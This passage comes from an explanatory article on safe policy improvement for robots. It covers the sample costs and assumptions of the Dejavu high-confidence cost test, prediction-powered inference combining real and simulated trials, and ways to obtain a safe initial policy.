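| HCPI | 9.86 million | 9.86 million | 0.98 million |
| CPO | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| SPiDR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dejavu's PointGoal figure corresponds to about 8,650 episodes, or 43 days for a robot that completes 200 a day. The robot could do useful work during that time because a safe policy controls it. SPiDR's figure of zero does not include tuning. Tangri and Calliess tried four or five penalty weights per task for SPiDR, on three production seeds each, but used the same main settings for Dejavu throughout.

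The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the statistical test. Dejavu's candidates trained for 4.1 million simulated steps each, while HCPI had to find its candidates in 64 production episodes per round, so some of Dejavu's advantage probably comes from better candidates.

Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10% guarantee. Even if no run had deployed an unsafe policy, the zero-failure bound on the rate of unsafe deployment would be about 14%. The cost limits were far above zero. If violations are spread evenly over an episode, a discounted cost of 8 on PointGoal corresponds to about 80 unsafe steps out of 1,000.

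### Why simulator quality changes only the amount of data

A poor simulator tends to produce worse candidates, but it isn't used to evaluate them. Tangri and Calliess prove that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, and that the simulator's accuracy affects how much production data a candidate needs.

The amount depends on the slack *s*, the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's true cost. If Γ is the gap between the largest possible reweighted cost and the limit, the expected number of episodes is at least

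$$2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{\Gamma}{s}.$$

On PointGoal, the discounted cost of an episode can reach 100 and the weight 2.72, so Γ is about 264. For the first test, with an allowance of 0.01875, the formula gives:

| Candidate's true cost | Slack below the limit of 8 | Minimum expected episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 260 |
| 4 | 4 | 530 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1 | 2,100 |

If a poor simulator produces a candidate with a true cost of 6 where an accurate one would have produced a candidate with a true cost of 4, the minimum amount of data doubles. The amount actually needed can grow faster when the reweighted costs vary a lot. A candidate with a true cost above 8 has negative slack, so it can pass only through the small chance of error that the test allows, however much data is collected.

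Certifying near-zero cost in this way would be hard. By the same formula, with a limit of 0.1 instead of 8, a candidate that never incurred any cost would need more than 22,000 episodes, over twice the entire production budget for PointGoal. It would need so many because the test has to allow for a rare episode with a reweighted cost of 272.

Other estimators need less data but give less certain guarantees. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated control task, HCPI needed 900 episodes to improve the policy safely with an exact bound, but as few as 50 with an approximate bound based on resampling the data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also reports needing much less data when resampling is combined with a learned model of the system, but its guarantees are approximate too.

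*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tests safety before release with a Student t-test, which assumes that the average of the reweighted results is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues found this test cautious for lower bounds on reward when a few weights are very large. With such weights, the test is dangerous for an upper bound on cost, because a small sample usually misses the rare episodes that would raise the average.

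A doubly robust estimator uses a model to predict rewards or costs and reweights only the prediction errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that using it improved policies much more than using plain importance weighting, which could not be used to accept a policy too different from the old one. Tangri and Calliess decided against it because it would triple the range of possible values in their test. That would at least double both Γ and the minimum in the formula above.

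### Conditions that the data must meet

**Overlapping actions.** The safe policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take. A controller that always brakes at the same point provides no evidence about braking later. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their cooling plants, where the hand-written rules had rarely varied many settings. If the records lack an action, they also lack its costs, so the estimate is too low. A low estimate leads to an unnecessary rejection in HCPI, which estimates reward, but it can let an unsafe policy pass a cost test.

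**Bounded weights.** Dejavu's proof assumes that the weights never exceed the cap. An operator can check this by averaging the capped weights, since uncapped weights average exactly 1 when the actions overlap. The average was 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, so the assumption did not fully hold in any experiment.

If the average had been 0.92 at every step on PointGoal, the test could have missed up to 8 units of discounted cost, which is the entire limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, since it would reach 8 only if the capped weights always coincided with unsafe steps. The evidence that the deployed policies were safe therefore comes from the separate evaluation episodes, which a real operator would not have before deployment.

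Tangri and Calliess assume that episodes are independent and share the same dynamics and distribution of starting states, so records from a dry floor in summer do not support a guarantee for a wet floor in winter. They list as a further limitation that many machines run continuously, without resets between episodes.

Passing the test means that the expected cost is below the limit, with the stated confidence. Because the limit applies to average cost, a policy can satisfy it despite rare severe episodes. An operator worried about those would need a different cost function or a separate test.

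### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Once a team is willing to run the new policy on the real system, simulation can make each trial more informative. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. They run the policy in *n* real situations and in simulated copies of them, then in *N* more simulated situations. With Y_i as the real score and f_i as the simulated score, the estimate is

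$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average error in the paired trials.

One experiment tested whether a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. A score of 1 meant complete success, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The test used 60 real objects, simulated copies of them, and 700 other simulated objects. Scores averaged 0.246 on the real objects and 0.188 on their simulated copies, so the simulator underestimated performance by 0.058. Adding this difference to the average of all the simulated scores, about 0.175, gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

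The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach the same width without simulation. This saving is useful but modest, because the 60 pairs still limit how precisely the team can measure the simulator's error.

The guarantee also assumes that the real and additional simulated situations come from the same distribution. That assumption holds only approximately here, because the additional objects came from a different collection, which the team filtered to resemble the real ones.

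The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. In another experiment, the robot almost always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.983. The simulator could not predict the few failures, and the additional simulations did not narrow the interval.

Near-zero cost is an extreme version of this problem. If every simulated episode has a cost of exactly 0, every f_i is 0 and the formula reduces to the average of the real trials, so a million simulated episodes would add nothing to 60 real ones. Simulation would become useful again if the team measured something that varies, such as the robot's smallest distance from a hazard, both in simulation and on the real robot.

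*Sim2Val* (2025) reports similar savings for autonomous driving and four-legged robots, using a related technique called control variates. Badithela and colleagues warn that, with few real trials, its intervals may contain the true value less often than stated. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to robot manipulation, using simulated copies built with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs scenes from images.

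### Where no safe policy exists yet

Dejavu needs a first policy that is safe by design or that the operator has verified by running it. For PointGoal, Tangri and Calliess trained this policy in simulation with a cost limit of 1 instead of 8, then ran it for 256 production episodes. They chose the stricter limit by testing policies under the most adverse production settings. An engineer with a real robot would not know those settings.

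A robot that stands still is safe in many settings, but its records contain no movements to reweight. A slow conventional controller is a better initial source of data if engineers can safely add small random variations to its actions. Records from a human operator are harder to use because the weights require the probability of each action, which engineers can't observe directly in a person.

If no such controller exists, a team could train a first policy with a cautious method such as SPiDR, or search for one with feedback from real trials, as Kaushik and colleagues did. Either way, the team would have to verify the policy on the real system before Dejavu could build on it. The first real runs are still risky, so the team should limit the harm from mistakes, for example by using low speeds, soft obstacles and an empty room. If a person stops the robot to prevent a collision, the team should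 count that episode as a violation.

Some mistakes do serious harm even the first time, such as a large overdose of insulin or a car hitting a pedestrian. Where such mistakes are possible, the team can first run the new policy on live data without giving it control, as the I-24 team did, but this cannot show what would have happened after an action that nobody took.
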